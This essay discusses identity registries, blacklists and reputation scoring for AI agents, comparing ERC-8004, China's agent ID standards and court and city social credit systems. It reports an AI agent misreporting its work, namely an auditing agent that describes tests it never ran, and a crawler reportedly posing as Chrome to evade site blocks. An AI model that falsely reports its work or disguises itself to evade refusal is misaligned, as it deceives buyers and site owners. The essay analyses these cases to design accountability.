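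Even in the top tier, the chip does not identify a person. Drake writes that human operators are "accommodated but not required", and the identity persists when the operator changes. A buyer could confirm that an agent is the same auditor as last year, and that its owner spent something to create it, but still have nobody to send a complaint to.

Drake also gives no one the power to erase or revoke an identity. Registrars compete, and an agent can move from one to another while keeping its number. Websites and marketplaces would decide for themselves whether to deal with the agent, using reputation services that the registry does not run.

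### China's identity codes for agents

China has begun to issue official codes to agents. The codes are based on GB/Z 185-2026, a series of standards in seven parts that cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, discovery, interaction and tool use. PlusStd's *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026), a standards listing, dates the part on identity codes to 22 May 2026, and regulators presented the series to the press on 26 June.

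The procedure resembles company registration. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), an identity registration service provider first verifies the agent. If the agent passes, the provider opens an account, assigns the agent a unique code, and issues credentials, which are digital proofs that it shows to others. Two agents must authenticate each other before they work together. The same checks apply when an agent looks for partners or calls on an outside tool.

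The standards also provide for updating, suspending, reactivating and revoking an identity. Suspension is a valuable option that ERC-8004 lacks. If an attacker hijacks the security auditor, a provider could suspend its identity code while the operator repairs the agent, then reactivate the code with its history intact. A provider could revoke the identity of an agent whose registration was false from the start.

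How well this works will depend on details missing from the ministry's explanation. The ministry did not describe what a provider must verify, or whether the agent's code links to the operator's unified social credit code. Such a link would be the obvious way to make somebody answer for the agent, since a firm already has this code and keeps it for life. The ministry also gave no grounds for suspension and no route of appeal.

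It is also unclear when a copy becomes a second agent with its own code. China's scheme for humanoid robots avoids this difficulty because each robot is a separate physical machine. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that every robot gets a 29-digit code.

Use of the agent codes is voluntary for now, although Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reported that state television described a framework for all AI agents. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a briefing for European industry, explains that the seven documents are technical guidance. The standards agency plans to make the identity code standards mandatory once pilot organisations have tested them and reported back. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China, including those of foreign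 companies, may then need a code.

The scheme is still small. In July, the total reached just over 2,000 codes for agents in key industries, according to 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a business news report that relays state television. No later total appears to be public. ERC-8004 has about a hundred times as many registrations, but that count is a poor measure of success because registration requires no verification and one agent can register several times.

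Official backing may matter more than the early numbers. Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom are among the 27 organisations in the first pilot group, according to the Science and Technology Daily report *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026). In May, three government bodies also called for work to put the standards into practice.

SESEC expects China to bring its agent protocols to international standards bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. There is still room for a common standard, since ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs* described security for agents as a collection of separate solutions from different providers. At the IETF, *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Yu, Li and Chen, 2026) has already proposed an architecture similar to the Chinese series, running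 from trusted registration and authentication through discovery to tool use.

### Naming the agent, the operator or the developer

The designs differ most in what they verify and in who can take an identity away.

| Design | What gets an identity | Who issues it | What they verify | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance IDs (Chan, Kolt and colleagues) | One instance, such as a chat session | The company deploying the system | Whatever that company checks | That company |
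| Delegation (South, Marro and colleagues) | A user, an agent and the permission between them | An identity provider | The user's account | The user can withdraw permission |
| Signed web requests | A web domain | The operator | Control of the domain | The operator |
| ERC-8004 | A token with a number | An automatic registry | Control of a blockchain address | Nobody |
| Chip-based registry (Drake) | An entity tied to a chip, in the top tiers | Competing registrars and one central registry | A certified chip not already in use | Nobody |
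| GB/Z 185-2026 | One agent | Registration service providers | The agent, by unstated criteria | Probably the provider |

Signed requests, ERC-8004 and Drake's chips can all show that the same party has come back without showing who it is. That is enough to inform buyers but not to get a refund or bring a lawsuit, and it deters only an operator who would lose something by abandoning the identity.

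A registry can list the agent, its operator or the developer of its model as the party responsible for the agent's actions. Listing only the agent gives the most precise record but the least leverage, because an agent owns nothing it could lose and its operator can replace it.

Tying an agent's identity to its developer has advantages, because there are few major developers, they can't easily change their names, and they can repair a fault in every copy of a model they host. But suppose 20,000 auditing agents, each with a different operator, run on one model, and 40 of the operators order forgeries. Blacklisting the developer would punish 19,960 innocent operators, and the 40 could move to another model. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may not know who their users are.

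The operator is usually the best party to name because it chooses the agent's instructions, takes the money and, if it is a company, already has a registration number. The main objection is that operators can hide behind new companies, as owners of blacklisted Chinese firms can. A registry could also ask for the name of a responsible individual, though this would reduce that person's privacy. Another objection is that it can be unclear who the operator is. When someone uses a ready-made shopping agent, the company hosting it controls nearly everything except the request. Holding the customer responsible would punish a person who could not inspect or fix the agent, so the registry should name the host unless the customer asked for the misconduct.

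Naming operators is the right priority if most misconduct is deliberate, because operators are the people to deter. But if most of it comes from flaws in a few widely used models, naming operators will produce long lists of people who did nothing wrong, without fixing the flaws. A registry can allow for both possibilities by making operators subject to listing, scoring each version of an agent separately, and sending reports of shared faults to the developer.

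### Privacy and the power of issuers

A permanent number can expose a person even if it contains no name. Once someone links the number to that person, perhaps through a delivery address, every other transaction under it can be traced to them too. A person whose agent asks about HIV treatment and also buys groceries may not want the same number on both. On a public blockchain, the trail is also permanent. ERC-8004 describes the inability to delete its pointers as a safeguard for audits.

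Supporters of identification can reply that the public doesn't need to see the name. An issuer could verify the operator, publish only a pseudonym, and disclose the identity when a court orders it. Friedman and Resnick suggested a cryptographic method by which an intermediary could give each person a single pseudonym for a given forum without learning which pseudonym it was. That would keep people anonymous and stop them from returning under a new name, but a cheated buyer would have nobody to sue.

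Privacy advocates rightly object that thieves can steal the issuer's file of names and that courts can be unjust. The court that ruled against Liu Hu could easily have ordered an issuer to name an anonymous journalist. The best response is to ask for names less often. Chan, Kolt and colleagues thought IDs were most warranted where AI systems could have a large effect, such as by making financial transactions or contacting people. An agent that sells audits or holds customers' money could be required to have a verified operator, while one that only reads web pages or asks questions could remain anonymous. This would leave out some harmful conduct, including mass scraping, but websites can limit scraping by restricting traffic without knowing anyone's name.

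Issuers also gain power over who may take part. If marketplaces accept only agents with a code, an issuer can shut out an operator without proof of misconduct by refusing to register it. Mandatory codes in China would give registration providers this power over a whole national market. Defenders of the codes can fairly reply that somebody has to do the checking, and that ERC-8004 shows the problems with unchecked registration.

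Drake proposes competition among issuers, which would let an operator refused by one apply to another. Competition could also reward the laxest issuer, since dishonest operators would seek it out. Central control would remain, because Drake's governance authority would accredit the registrars and manage the list of chip manufacturers they trust.

Drake's ban on revoking identities is close to how China handles misconduct by firms. A blacklisted company keeps its unified social credit code, and the listing works because other agencies can still look up that code. If a registry revoked the auditor's identity for forging a report, the complaint would stay attached to a number no longer in use, and the operator would have one more reason to come back under a new one. Revocation is better reserved for stolen keys and false registrations, while an agent caught cheating should keep its number, with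 the finding against it on display.

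## Deciding who goes on the list

A permanent number lets a finding of misconduct follow an agent, but someone must first make the finding. China's courts have made such findings against debtors millions of times since 2013, and their rules are short enough that one person's case can be traced through every step.

### One debtor's route to the court blacklist

Suppose Chen, who owns a small furniture workshop, takes delivery of timber worth 300,000 yuan and does not pay. The supplier sues and wins, but Chen still does not pay, so the supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment. Chinese courts had long struggled to enforce judgments, and this was damaging their credibility, according to China Justice Observer's *How Does China's System of Dishonest Judgment Debtors Operate?* (2019). The courts created the blacklist to press debtors like Chen into paying.

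The court sends Chen an enforcement notice. Under the Supreme People's Court's blacklist rules, as revised in 2017, the notice must warn her about the list. The supplier can then apply to have her listed, and the court has 15 days to examine the application and decide. The court can also act without an application. Either way, it must find that Chen has not carried out the judgment and that at least one of six grounds applies:

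1. She is able to carry out the judgment but refuses.
2. She obstructs enforcement, for example with forged evidence, violence or threats.
3. She evades enforcement through a sham lawsuit or arbitration, or by hiding or transferring property.
4. She breaks the rules on reporting her property to the court.
5. She violates a consumption restriction, the separate order that bars a debtor from flights and other costly spending.
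6. She refuses, without good reason, to honour a settlement that she reached with the supplier during enforcement.

Failing to pay is therefore not enough to put a debtor on the list. If the workshop burned down and Chen has nothing left, she can stay off the list by reporting her property truthfully and obeying the court's other orders.

The court also cannot use the first ground if Chen has given adequate security for the debt, if the court has already frozen or seized enough property to cover it, or if it is not yet her turn to perform. Nor can it use this ground against any other debtor who lacks the means to pay or is not really refusing to. Courts may not list minors on any ground.

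These exemptions do not apply to the other five grounds. Under the original 2013 rules, a court could list debtors on any ground only if they were able to pay. The 2017 revision kept that condition only for the first ground. If Chen has no money and ignores the property report, the court can now list her for two years. A decent argument for the change is that the court may not be able to tell whether she has money until she files the report. But a debtor who is confused by the paperwork can now get the same public label as one who is hiding a lot of money.

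The ability-to-perform test also excludes few people when a judgment requires something other than money. Almost anyone can apologize, so once the court ruled Liu Hu's apology insincere, he would have met the first ground for listing almost automatically.

If the court decides to list Chen, it must give written reasons, and its president must sign the decision. The decision takes effect that day, possibly before Chen has received it. The rules set no standard of proof and do not require the court to hear her side first. She can ask for a correction only after she is listed.

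The court then enters her in a national database that anyone can search, as China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018) explains. It may also publish her name in newspapers, on television or on its noticeboard. Her entry gives:

- her name, sex, age and identity number, part of which the courts now obscure
- what the judgment required and how much of it she has done
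- what she did that was dishonest
- the case number, the date the case opened and the courts or other bodies involved

For a firm, the entry shows its name, its unified social credit code and the name of its legal representative.

The description of the conduct is one of the better features of the design, because a bank that reads it can tell a debtor who threatened a bailiff from one who failed to submit a form. The bank loses this information if its software only checks whether a name is on the list.

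### How many people the courts have listed

By November 2017, the courts had published the details of 8.87 million people (Cao, 2017, *Information of 9 million defaulters made public since 2013*). By March 2018 the total was 9.961 million "person-times", which counts a person once for each listing. If both figures come from the same series, the courts were adding more than a quarter of a million entries a month. Both figures are running totals, so they don't show how many people were on the list at any one time.

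The numbers have since begun to fall, dropping in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Shao Changmao, a deputy head of the Supreme People's Court's enforcement department (Cao, 2026, *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*). The article refers both to people "added to" the list and to people "on" it, which are different quantities, and gives no total for either.

Shao called the fall a "positive signal" that enforcement was working. That may be right, but the fall could also mean that judges had become more sparing with the list, or that courts had found other ways to collect. In 2025 the courts upgraded their online system for tracing debtors' assets, and a court that can find and seize Chen's money has less reason to publish her name.

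### Regulators' lists start with a penalty

Courts are only one of the bodies that keep official blacklists in China. The city of Yinchuan's summary of the 2024 national catalogue lists whom each blacklist covers, its legal basis and which body decides who goes on it. For example, finance departments list suppliers banned from government procurement, and labour departments list employers who seriously underpay migrant workers. Each list needs a basis in law or in a central policy document, according to 国家发展改革委's *关于《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的说明* (2024), a note from China's main planning agency.

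Two regulators issued new listing rules in the summer of 2026, and both generally require an official penalty before a listing. Under the market regulator's measures, in force since 15 July, case handlers investigate and impose a relatively severe penalty, then notify a separate credit office, which handles the listing (LexisNexis, *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities*, 2026). New grounds for listing include commercial bribery, serious falsehoods in a company's public filings and carrying certain liquid foods in bulk by road without a licence, according to CCTV's report on the regulator's June briefing.

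Suppose the regulator plans to fine a haulier for carrying cooking oil without a licence. Wang Wei, a professor at the Central Party School, told CCTV in July that the notice of the proposed penalty should also tell the haulier about the proposed listing. The haulier can object, and if the objection succeeds, the regulator does not list it.

The financial regulator set 1 October as the starting date for its rules. They cover banks, insurers, their staff and their owners, among others, and the regulator said that ordinary dishonesty would not lead to a listing, as Xinhua reported in July. There are three routes onto the list, set out in the full text that Zhitong Finance (2026) republished:

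- The regulator has revoked an institution's licence, or has banned a person from the industry for life.
- The regulator has imposed a heavier penalty for conduct such as loan fraud or bribery to get a permit, and the conduct seriously disrupted the market.
- Someone is able to obey a decision by the regulator but refuses, and a court has issued an enforcement ruling.

The regulator must then send an advance notice with its reasons. The recipient has ten working days to respond in writing, and officials normally have 20 more to check the response. A local office needs the provincial office's approval to list someone.

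| List | What must come first | Warning | Chance to object before listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court blacklist | A judgment or similar ruling, and one of six kinds of conduct | A general warning in the enforcement notice | None required |
| Market regulator | Usually a relatively severe penalty | Notice of the proposed listing, alongside notice of the penalty | Yes |
| Financial regulator | A severe penalty, or a court's enforcement ruling | Notice with reasons | Ten working days |

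The main advantage of basing a listing on a penalty is that an office with legal powers and a case file has already investigated. Dong Ximiao, an economist at a consumer finance company, told Economic Information Daily (2026) that the financial rules target the worst offenders without excessive punishment, but he thought the definitions needed more work. The drawbacks are that the listing punishes the same conduct a second time and carries over any mistake in the penalty, much as the court blacklist carries over unjust judgments.

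It is also unclear how much discretion the listing office should have. The market regulator's 2021 rules required officials to weigh malice, how often the conduct had occurred, how long it lasted and how much harm it did. They also exempted anyone who could prove a lack of intent. In a draft revision of October 2025, the regulator proposed deleting that whole article, saying it wanted to stop officials from judging the same conduct twice. This would make listings faster and more uniform, but officials would no longer consider whether a firm that has already paid a fine also deserves to be blacklisted.

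### Who could find the facts about an agent

Most misconduct by agents will never produce a judgment or an official penalty. In the security auditor example, a buyer says the report describes tests the agent never ran, and the seller insists the agent ran them. A court, a platform, a standards body or a crowd of other buyers could try to settle the dispute.

A court can order the seller to hand over its logs and must hear both sides. If a court has already ruled, a registry should usually rely on the ruling instead of starting again. But hardly anyone will sue over a $20 audit, so a registry that waited for judgments would miss nearly all small frauds.

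A marketplace might decide the same dispute within hours, because it already holds the messages and the payment record. It may also hold the logs, if the agent runs on its servers. But it may be too lenient with a seller whose work earns it a commission, or too harsh if it sells a rival auditing agent. Its staff may also know no more about security than the buyer does.

Standards bodies are better placed to define misconduct than to detect it. A standards body could specify what an audit report must contain and which logs the seller must keep, so that an outsider can later check whether the tests took place, but it would rarely see individual sales. Large companies often have the most time to work on standards, and they may favour rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

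Buyers' reports cost little to collect and cover more transactions than any other source, but they are easy to fake, as the coordinated reviewers on ERC-8004 show. Honest buyers can also get the wrong agents listed. Suppose a registry lists any agent that receives three complaints in a year, and an honest auditor does 1,000 jobs in that time. If 0.5% of its customers complain by mistake, it can expect five complaints, and if these arrive independently, the chance of at least three is about 88%. Meanwhile, a fraudster who cheats two customers and leaves never reaches the threshold. Using a complaint rate instead would help the honest auditor, but a rate based on two jobs is unreliable.

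These strengths complement each other fairly well. Buyers can report problems, the platform can preserve the evidence, and an independent arbitrator can apply a definition that a standards body has published. The arbitrator's fee may exceed the price of the audit, so it makes sense to reserve this process for exclusion and let a doubtful complaint at most lower a score.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity

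Platforms already exclude software agents. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, keeps a list of "verified bots" that identify themselves honestly and respect websites' rules. In a public dispute in August 2025, it removed the AI search company Perplexity from the list and added rules to block what it described as Perplexity's disguised crawling.

*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes a test Cloudflare ran after customers complained that Perplexity was still reading their sites even though they had blocked its declared bots. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and gave each a robots.txt file telling bots to keep out. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bot, another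 crawler posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare estimated this disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day. When it ran the same test on ChatGPT, OpenAI's bot read the robots.txt file and stopped.

Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that websites should not treat its assistant as a crawler, because the assistant acts for its user, much as a browser does. A crawler collects pages in bulk to build an index, whereas Perplexity's assistant fetches a page because a person has just asked about it.

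If Perplexity's figure is right, it made at most 1.5% of the requests that Cloudflare attributed to it. Even such a large miscount would not explain how Perplexity returned information from pages on the test sites that were closed to bots. The argument about definitions is a better answer to that test, because Cloudflare's staff had asked the questions as users, but it does not justify posing as Chrome after a site has refused entry. A website owner may reasonably want to turn away assistants as well as crawlers, and can't do so if they are disguised.

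Cloudflare's test, which compared Perplexity with another company, was good evidence, and Cloudflare published its method so that Perplexity could respond. The procedure was weaker because Cloudflare investigated, decided and imposed the penalty itself, and announced the finding and the removal together. It also had a commercial interest: it sells protection against bots, and a month earlier it had launched a service that lets websites charge AI crawlers. None of this shows that Cloudflare was wrong, but the decision would have been easier to trust if someone else had made it. An agreed definition of a crawler would also have settled part of the argument in advance.

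### Vouch and the open-source projects

Volunteers maintain open-source software projects, and anyone can propose a change to the code. Preparing a change used to take enough effort to discourage people who did not understand the project. An AI tool can now produce a plausible but useless change in minutes, and a maintainer may need an hour to discover that it's useless.

In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch. Each project that uses it keeps a plain text file of usernames. Maintainers can vouch for people they trust, who may then take part in activities the project has restricted. Maintainers can also block people by denouncing them, which means listing their username with a minus sign in front and, optionally, a reason.

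Vouch lists the person who submits the code, regardless of which model wrote it, so contributors answer for whatever their agents produce. Each project decides who may vouch or denounce, on what grounds and with what consequences. Projects do not have to define offences, require evidence or give notice.

This seems acceptable for a single project. The maintainers volunteer their time, they can see the bad code themselves, and anyone they turn away can contribute elsewhere. Few people would expect a hearing before a volunteer declined to read their work.

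A denunciation can have wider effects when projects share their lists. Vouch can read other projects' files so that projects with similar values can build a wider web of trust. If fifty projects import one another's denunciations, one irritated maintainer could shut a contributor out of all fifty, and the maintainers of the other forty-nine might never see the code that caused the quarrel. China's joint punishment works in a similar way, although the first agency at least has to follow a written rule. Projects could reduce the danger by importing only denunciations that come with a reason and a link to the rejected code, or by treating imported denunciations as a prompt to look more closely.

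### What China plans for companies that build agents

China's government has also proposed judging conduct in the agent industry. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three government bodies jointly issued a policy on AI agents, the Implementation Opinions, on 8 May 2026. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, Point 14, on credit evaluation, calls on officials to guide industry organisations in setting up voluntary evaluation schemes for "market participants in the agent ecosystem".

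The schemes would evaluate and lawfully discipline four kinds of conduct: abuse of technology, pushing users into purchases, false advertising and hiding information about defects. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary of Caixin's reporting, describes the same four. The opinions encourage developers, development platforms, distribution platforms and service providers to join the schemes.

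Point 14 targets businesses. It does not provide for scoring or blacklisting the agents themselves, and it does not mention people who use them. A company that sells audits through an agent would presumably count as a service provider, while someone who asks an assistant to book a holiday would not. Another part of the opinions calls for work on registration platforms that would record agents' identities, capabilities and any compliance certificates, but it does not connect those records to credit evaluation.

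It is unclear how a voluntary scheme would discipline anyone. An industry association can expel a member or publish a poor rating, but the worst companies may never join. It also could not turn its own ratings into an official list of serious offenders, because such lists need a basis in law or central policy. The pressure would have to come from others, such as an app store that refused to carry unrated agents, and joining would then no longer really be voluntary.

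Some of the four offences are also much clearer than others. Hiding a defect is fairly specific, since an investigator can ask what the company knew and when. "Technology abuse" is so vague that an association could use it against a company that runs scams, or against one whose agent helps users compare prices in a way that the association's larger members dislike.

### A test for a listing ground

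A ground for exclusion should define the conduct, set a standard of proof, name who decides and give the operator notice. For the security auditor, it might read as follows:

The registry may list an operator whose agent delivers an audit report describing tests it did not run, if the operator knew of the fault or failed to correct it within 14 days of a warning. An independent arbitrator must find it at least 90% likely that these conditions were met. The operator has ten working days to respond before the listing takes effect.

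The definition covers cases where the agent may have invented the tests without anyone wanting it to, a problem that hardly arises with debtors. Language models sometimes describe work they have not done. The operator's intent makes little difference to a buyer choosing an auditor, so the false report should lower the agent's score either way. Excluding the operator is a much more severe penalty, and the 14-day condition limits it to operators who ordered the forgery or did not fix the fault. An operator could still claim never to have received the warning, so the registry needs a verified contact address.

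The right standard of proof depends on the penalty. Let *p* be the probability that the operator is guilty, *B* the loss to buyers that listing a guilty operator would prevent, and *H* the harm that listing would do to an innocent one. Listing does more good than harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{H}{H + B}$$

If excluding an honest auditor would cost it $90,000 in lost business, and excluding a dishonest one would save buyers $10,000, the registry should be at least 90% sure that an auditor is dishonest before excluding it. A warning label might cost an honest auditor $2,000 and save buyers $6,000 when the auditor is dishonest, so being 25% sure would be enough. Nobody will know these amounts exactly, but even rough guesses show why exclusions and warnings should have different standards.

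An automated checker will rarely reach 90% by itself. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, only about 15% of those flagged were guilty. Among agents also flagged by a second checker with the same error rates, about 77% would be guilty, and a third checker would raise this to 98%. These figures hold only if the checkers make errors independently. Three checkers built on the same model could easily make the same mistake on the same log.

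When the person who decides a listing is named, the operator knows where to send evidence and everyone else knows whom to hold responsible. The Chinese court rules do this well by requiring a court president to sign each listing. An arbitrator should have no stake in the seller or its rivals, and should not be paid more for finding operators guilty. If the registry uses an automatic threshold, it should name whoever set the threshold as the decider.

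Notice is the hardest part to defend when an agent is still doing harm, because ten working days would give a thief time to rob more buyers, move the money and prepare a new identity. In such cases, the registry can impose a temporary hold, which stops new jobs at once and lapses after, say, ten working days unless the arbitrator confirms it. An honest operator could still lose two weeks of business to a false alarm, so the registry should use holds only where the agent could do serious damage in the meantime. An auditing agent that has sent one buyer a doubtful report, for example, can keep working while its operator answers.

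## Scoring conduct in Chinese cities and in agent registries

A complaint too weak to put the security auditor on an exclusion list can still lower its score, but somebody must decide by how much. Officials in China's pilot cities set the amounts in advance for many kinds of conduct, while ERC-8004 leaves them to whoever writes the review.

### Suining's 1,000 points

In 2007, Suining had the lowest output per person of the 52 county-level areas in Jiangsu province. Local Party leaders partly blamed the residents, whom an official book called "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious". They hoped better morals would attract investment, and "mass credit" was one of their remedies, according to *Trust is good, control is better*.

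Officials went door to door, held public meetings, collected 5,000 questionnaires and revised the plan 19 times. In the final version, residents started with 1,000 points and gained or lost between 10 and 100 for each of 29 acts. The deductions included:

- 35 points for counterfeiting, breaching the one-child policy or clashing with urban management officers
- 50 points for theft, traffic violations or failings of family morality
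- 100 points for libel or spreading misinformation

Every quarter, the county would turn the totals into grades, from A for scores above 970 to D for scores below 600. Officials were supposed to use the grades when they awarded licences, contracts and welfare.

Adding points for different acts into one score sets how much each act counts relative to the others, and some of Suining's weights were strange. Running a red light lost a resident more points than selling counterfeit goods. A resident with no bonus points would fall to a D after five libels, nine traffic violations or twelve counterfeiting offences, while a single offence of any of these kinds was enough to lose an A.

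The county began collecting data in January 2010. In March it published the first results online and on the front page of the local newspaper. They covered 1,064 good acts and 1,926 bad ones, with the names, addresses and scores of the people involved.

Officials were proud of the scheme and gave interviews about it to the Southern Metropolis Daily, a newspaper known for its investigations. The paper then attacked the scheme, as did other journalists and academics. Some objected that the county was imposing on citizens the kind of moral rules that belong inside a family. Others compared the grades to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese forces issued in occupied China. Critics also noted that few residents seemed to have heard of the scheme.

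The head of the county's credit office defended the scores as "scientifically calculated". The county published a 10,000-word reply, took it down a few days later and stopped giving interviews. It removed some of the deductions but would not tell the press which ones. English-language accounts often wrongly report that it closed the system.

Official media later criticised other pilots too, usually for illegally restricting people's rights or tracking conduct unrelated to credit, as Brussee explains in *China's social credit score*. Suining had reportedly deducted points for petitions to the government and online comments, and Suzhou planned to penalise people who missed reservations or cheated in online games.

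### Rongcheng's paper tallies

Rongcheng, a city on the coast of Shandong province, ran one of the best-known later pilots. The South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, from early 2019, describes how Yang Qiuyun kept the tally in a Rongcheng village. Yang was one of ten "information gatherers" there, and the work left her no time to farm. She walked around every day with a pen and paper, wrote down what her neighbours had done for the village, and added up the points each month on a calculator.

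One man earned two points for spending eight hours installing a basketball hoop. Another earned 30 for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan, and two villagers earned ten each for having a son serving in the army in Tibet. At the rate of four hours per point used for the hoop, donating the television counted as much as 120 hours of labour, and having a son in the army counted as much as 40 hours. High scorers received rice, cooking oil and cash from the village committee. Villagers could lose points for littering or neglecting their parents, but Yang said nobody had lost any in the first year. Scorers may find it hard to take points from people they meet every day.

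The city also started every adult resident with 1,000 points, which they could gain or lose in more than 200 ways. People gained points for giving blood or attracting investment, and lost them for evading tax or breaking traffic rules. The city then graded residents from AAA to D. Those with the top grade received free medical check-ups, 30 cubic metres of free water a year, 300 yuan off their heating bills and easier bank loans. Those with a D lost access to government subsidies, jobs and contracts, and faced limits on borrowing.

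After seven years of promotion, few people on the city's streets had heard of the system. A taxi driver told the newspaper that it had "nothing to do with our lives". Public employees knew more, because public institutions required an A for permanent jobs and at least a B for contractors such as security guards. A senior employee at the city's hospital said she drove more carefully to protect her score.

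The score could also do serious damage. In July 2018, Rongcheng introduced deductions for people who petitioned the government in ways it disapproved of. A man surnamed Gao had sent more than 1,000 online letters asking for help with his mother's two-decade-old medical dispute. A rule against complaining repeatedly "in spite" set no limit on repeated deductions, so he lost ten points for each of 95 letters sent within three weeks and fell to a D. If he could have earned the 950 points back at the village's rate for labour, it would have taken him 3,800 hours.

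### The same starting score in different cities

The most detailed rules come from a city of a million people, which the researchers Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas call "Meritown" to conceal its identity. They analysed its 2019 rulebook and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarises their study.

| | Suining (2010) | Rongcheng (2019) | "Meritown" (2019 rules) |
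|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rules | 29 | More than 200 | 389 |
| Grades | A to D | AAA to D | AAA to D, in eight levels |
| Example of a deduction | 50 for a traffic violation | 10 for each repeated online petition | 50 for abusing a family member |
| Intended effect of a low grade | Worse access to licences, contracts and welfare | No subsidies or government jobs | Police monitoring for a D |

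All three systems started people at 1,000 points, but a score of 900 meant something different in each. Even within Meritown, the meaning changed when officials changed the rules. During the pandemic, they deducted ten points for not wearing a mask and gave people up to 100 for helping with disease control. A resident's score could therefore rise because of a new city campaign, even if the resident was no more trustworthy than before.

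Opportunities to earn points also varied. Rural residents faced 28% of the penalties and had access to 6% of the rewards, while urban residents faced 12% of the penalties and had access to 48% of the rewards, so a villager could behave as well as a city resident and still score lower.

Meritown's rules also let residents offset harm with good deeds. 300 hours of volunteer work earned a resident 50 points, exactly enough to make up for abusing a family member. Officials did not allow this for 71 severe offences, which lowered a resident's grade at once, whatever their points total. A drunk-driving conviction, for example, took someone from AAA to B.

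This was a sensible way to deal with drunk driving, but political conduct made up the largest share of the severe offences, at 25%. Two-thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. An override can stop a score from hiding serious harm, but it also makes the choice of offences more important.

### Central limits on city scores

In 2016, the State Council encouraged local experiments by proposing to "explore" a system for managing personal integrity scores. But by 2019, the central government had told cities that they could not use scores to penalise people and that any penalty had to be based on a formal legal document.

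Wenzhou, which had announced ambitious plans in 2014, switched to a reward-only scheme in 2019. Rongcheng made its system voluntary and reward-only in 2021. That December, the central government limited which kinds of behaviour local systems could include. According to Brussee, the authorities had tried something like a general score and decided they did not want it.

Under these limits, courts and regulators could still punish people through blacklists, whose rules at least named the misconduct, but a city could no longer punish someone just for having too few points.

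Officials still grade companies, mainly to decide which to inspect more often. A score is better suited to this, since a wrong grade may lead to an unnecessary inspection but doesn't shut the firm down. Even so, broad company scores can be misleading. Brussee notes that Alibaba had the highest possible credit score in Zhejiang province despite its monopolistic behaviour.

### How the ERC-8004 Reputation Registry works

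In the Chinese pilots, city officials decided which acts counted, how many points each was worth, and which grade a score earned. ERC-8004's Reputation Registry sets no such rules. Any blockchain address can rate any registered agent that it does not own and is not authorised to operate. Reviewers do not have to show they ever hired the agent.

A rating contains a number, up to two tags that identify what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with more detail. The blockchain stores whole numbers, so the reviewer also gives a number of decimal places. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) explains that software divides the stored number by ten for each decimal place. For example, an uptime of 99.77% is stored as 9977 with two decimal places.

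The number can have almost any value up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, and reviewers can make up their own tags. In the examples in SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenues of $560 are both recorded as 560.

Other software can request the mean of an agent's ratings from the registry. The request must specify which reviewers to include and can filter their ratings by tag. Without a tag, the registry averages all of those reviewers' ratings, even if they measure different things. An agent with a response time of 560 milliseconds, revenues of $560 and a success rate of 89% would have a mean of 403. This mean would rise if the agent earned more money, but also if it took longer to respond.

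Earlier versions had stricter rules. In Ethereum's first draft, an agent that accepted a client's task had to authorise the client to leave feedback. A later draft kept a form of authorisation and also required scores between 0 and 100. The version now in use has neither rule.

Authorisation would have stopped strangers from posting hostile ratings of an agent they had never hired. But an operator could still have authorised its own fake customers, and a dishonest agent could have withheld authorisation from anyone it planned to cheat. Open rating lets those victims complain, but it also allows ratings from strangers and fake customers.

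### What the public registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the registries' launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They also examined payment records and downloaded the files that agents and reviewers had linked to.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
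| Agents with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

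Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents did not even have a link to a registration file.

To find Sybil identities, the researchers traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it and flagged groups of reviewers with the same source. A shared source does not prove that one person controlled a group, because an employer or a cryptocurrency exchange can also fund many unrelated wallets. But the largest groups behaved like automated programs, working through long lists of agents and giving them the same few scores with the same tags. The exact percentages are uncertain, but most of these ratings probably did not come from independent customers.

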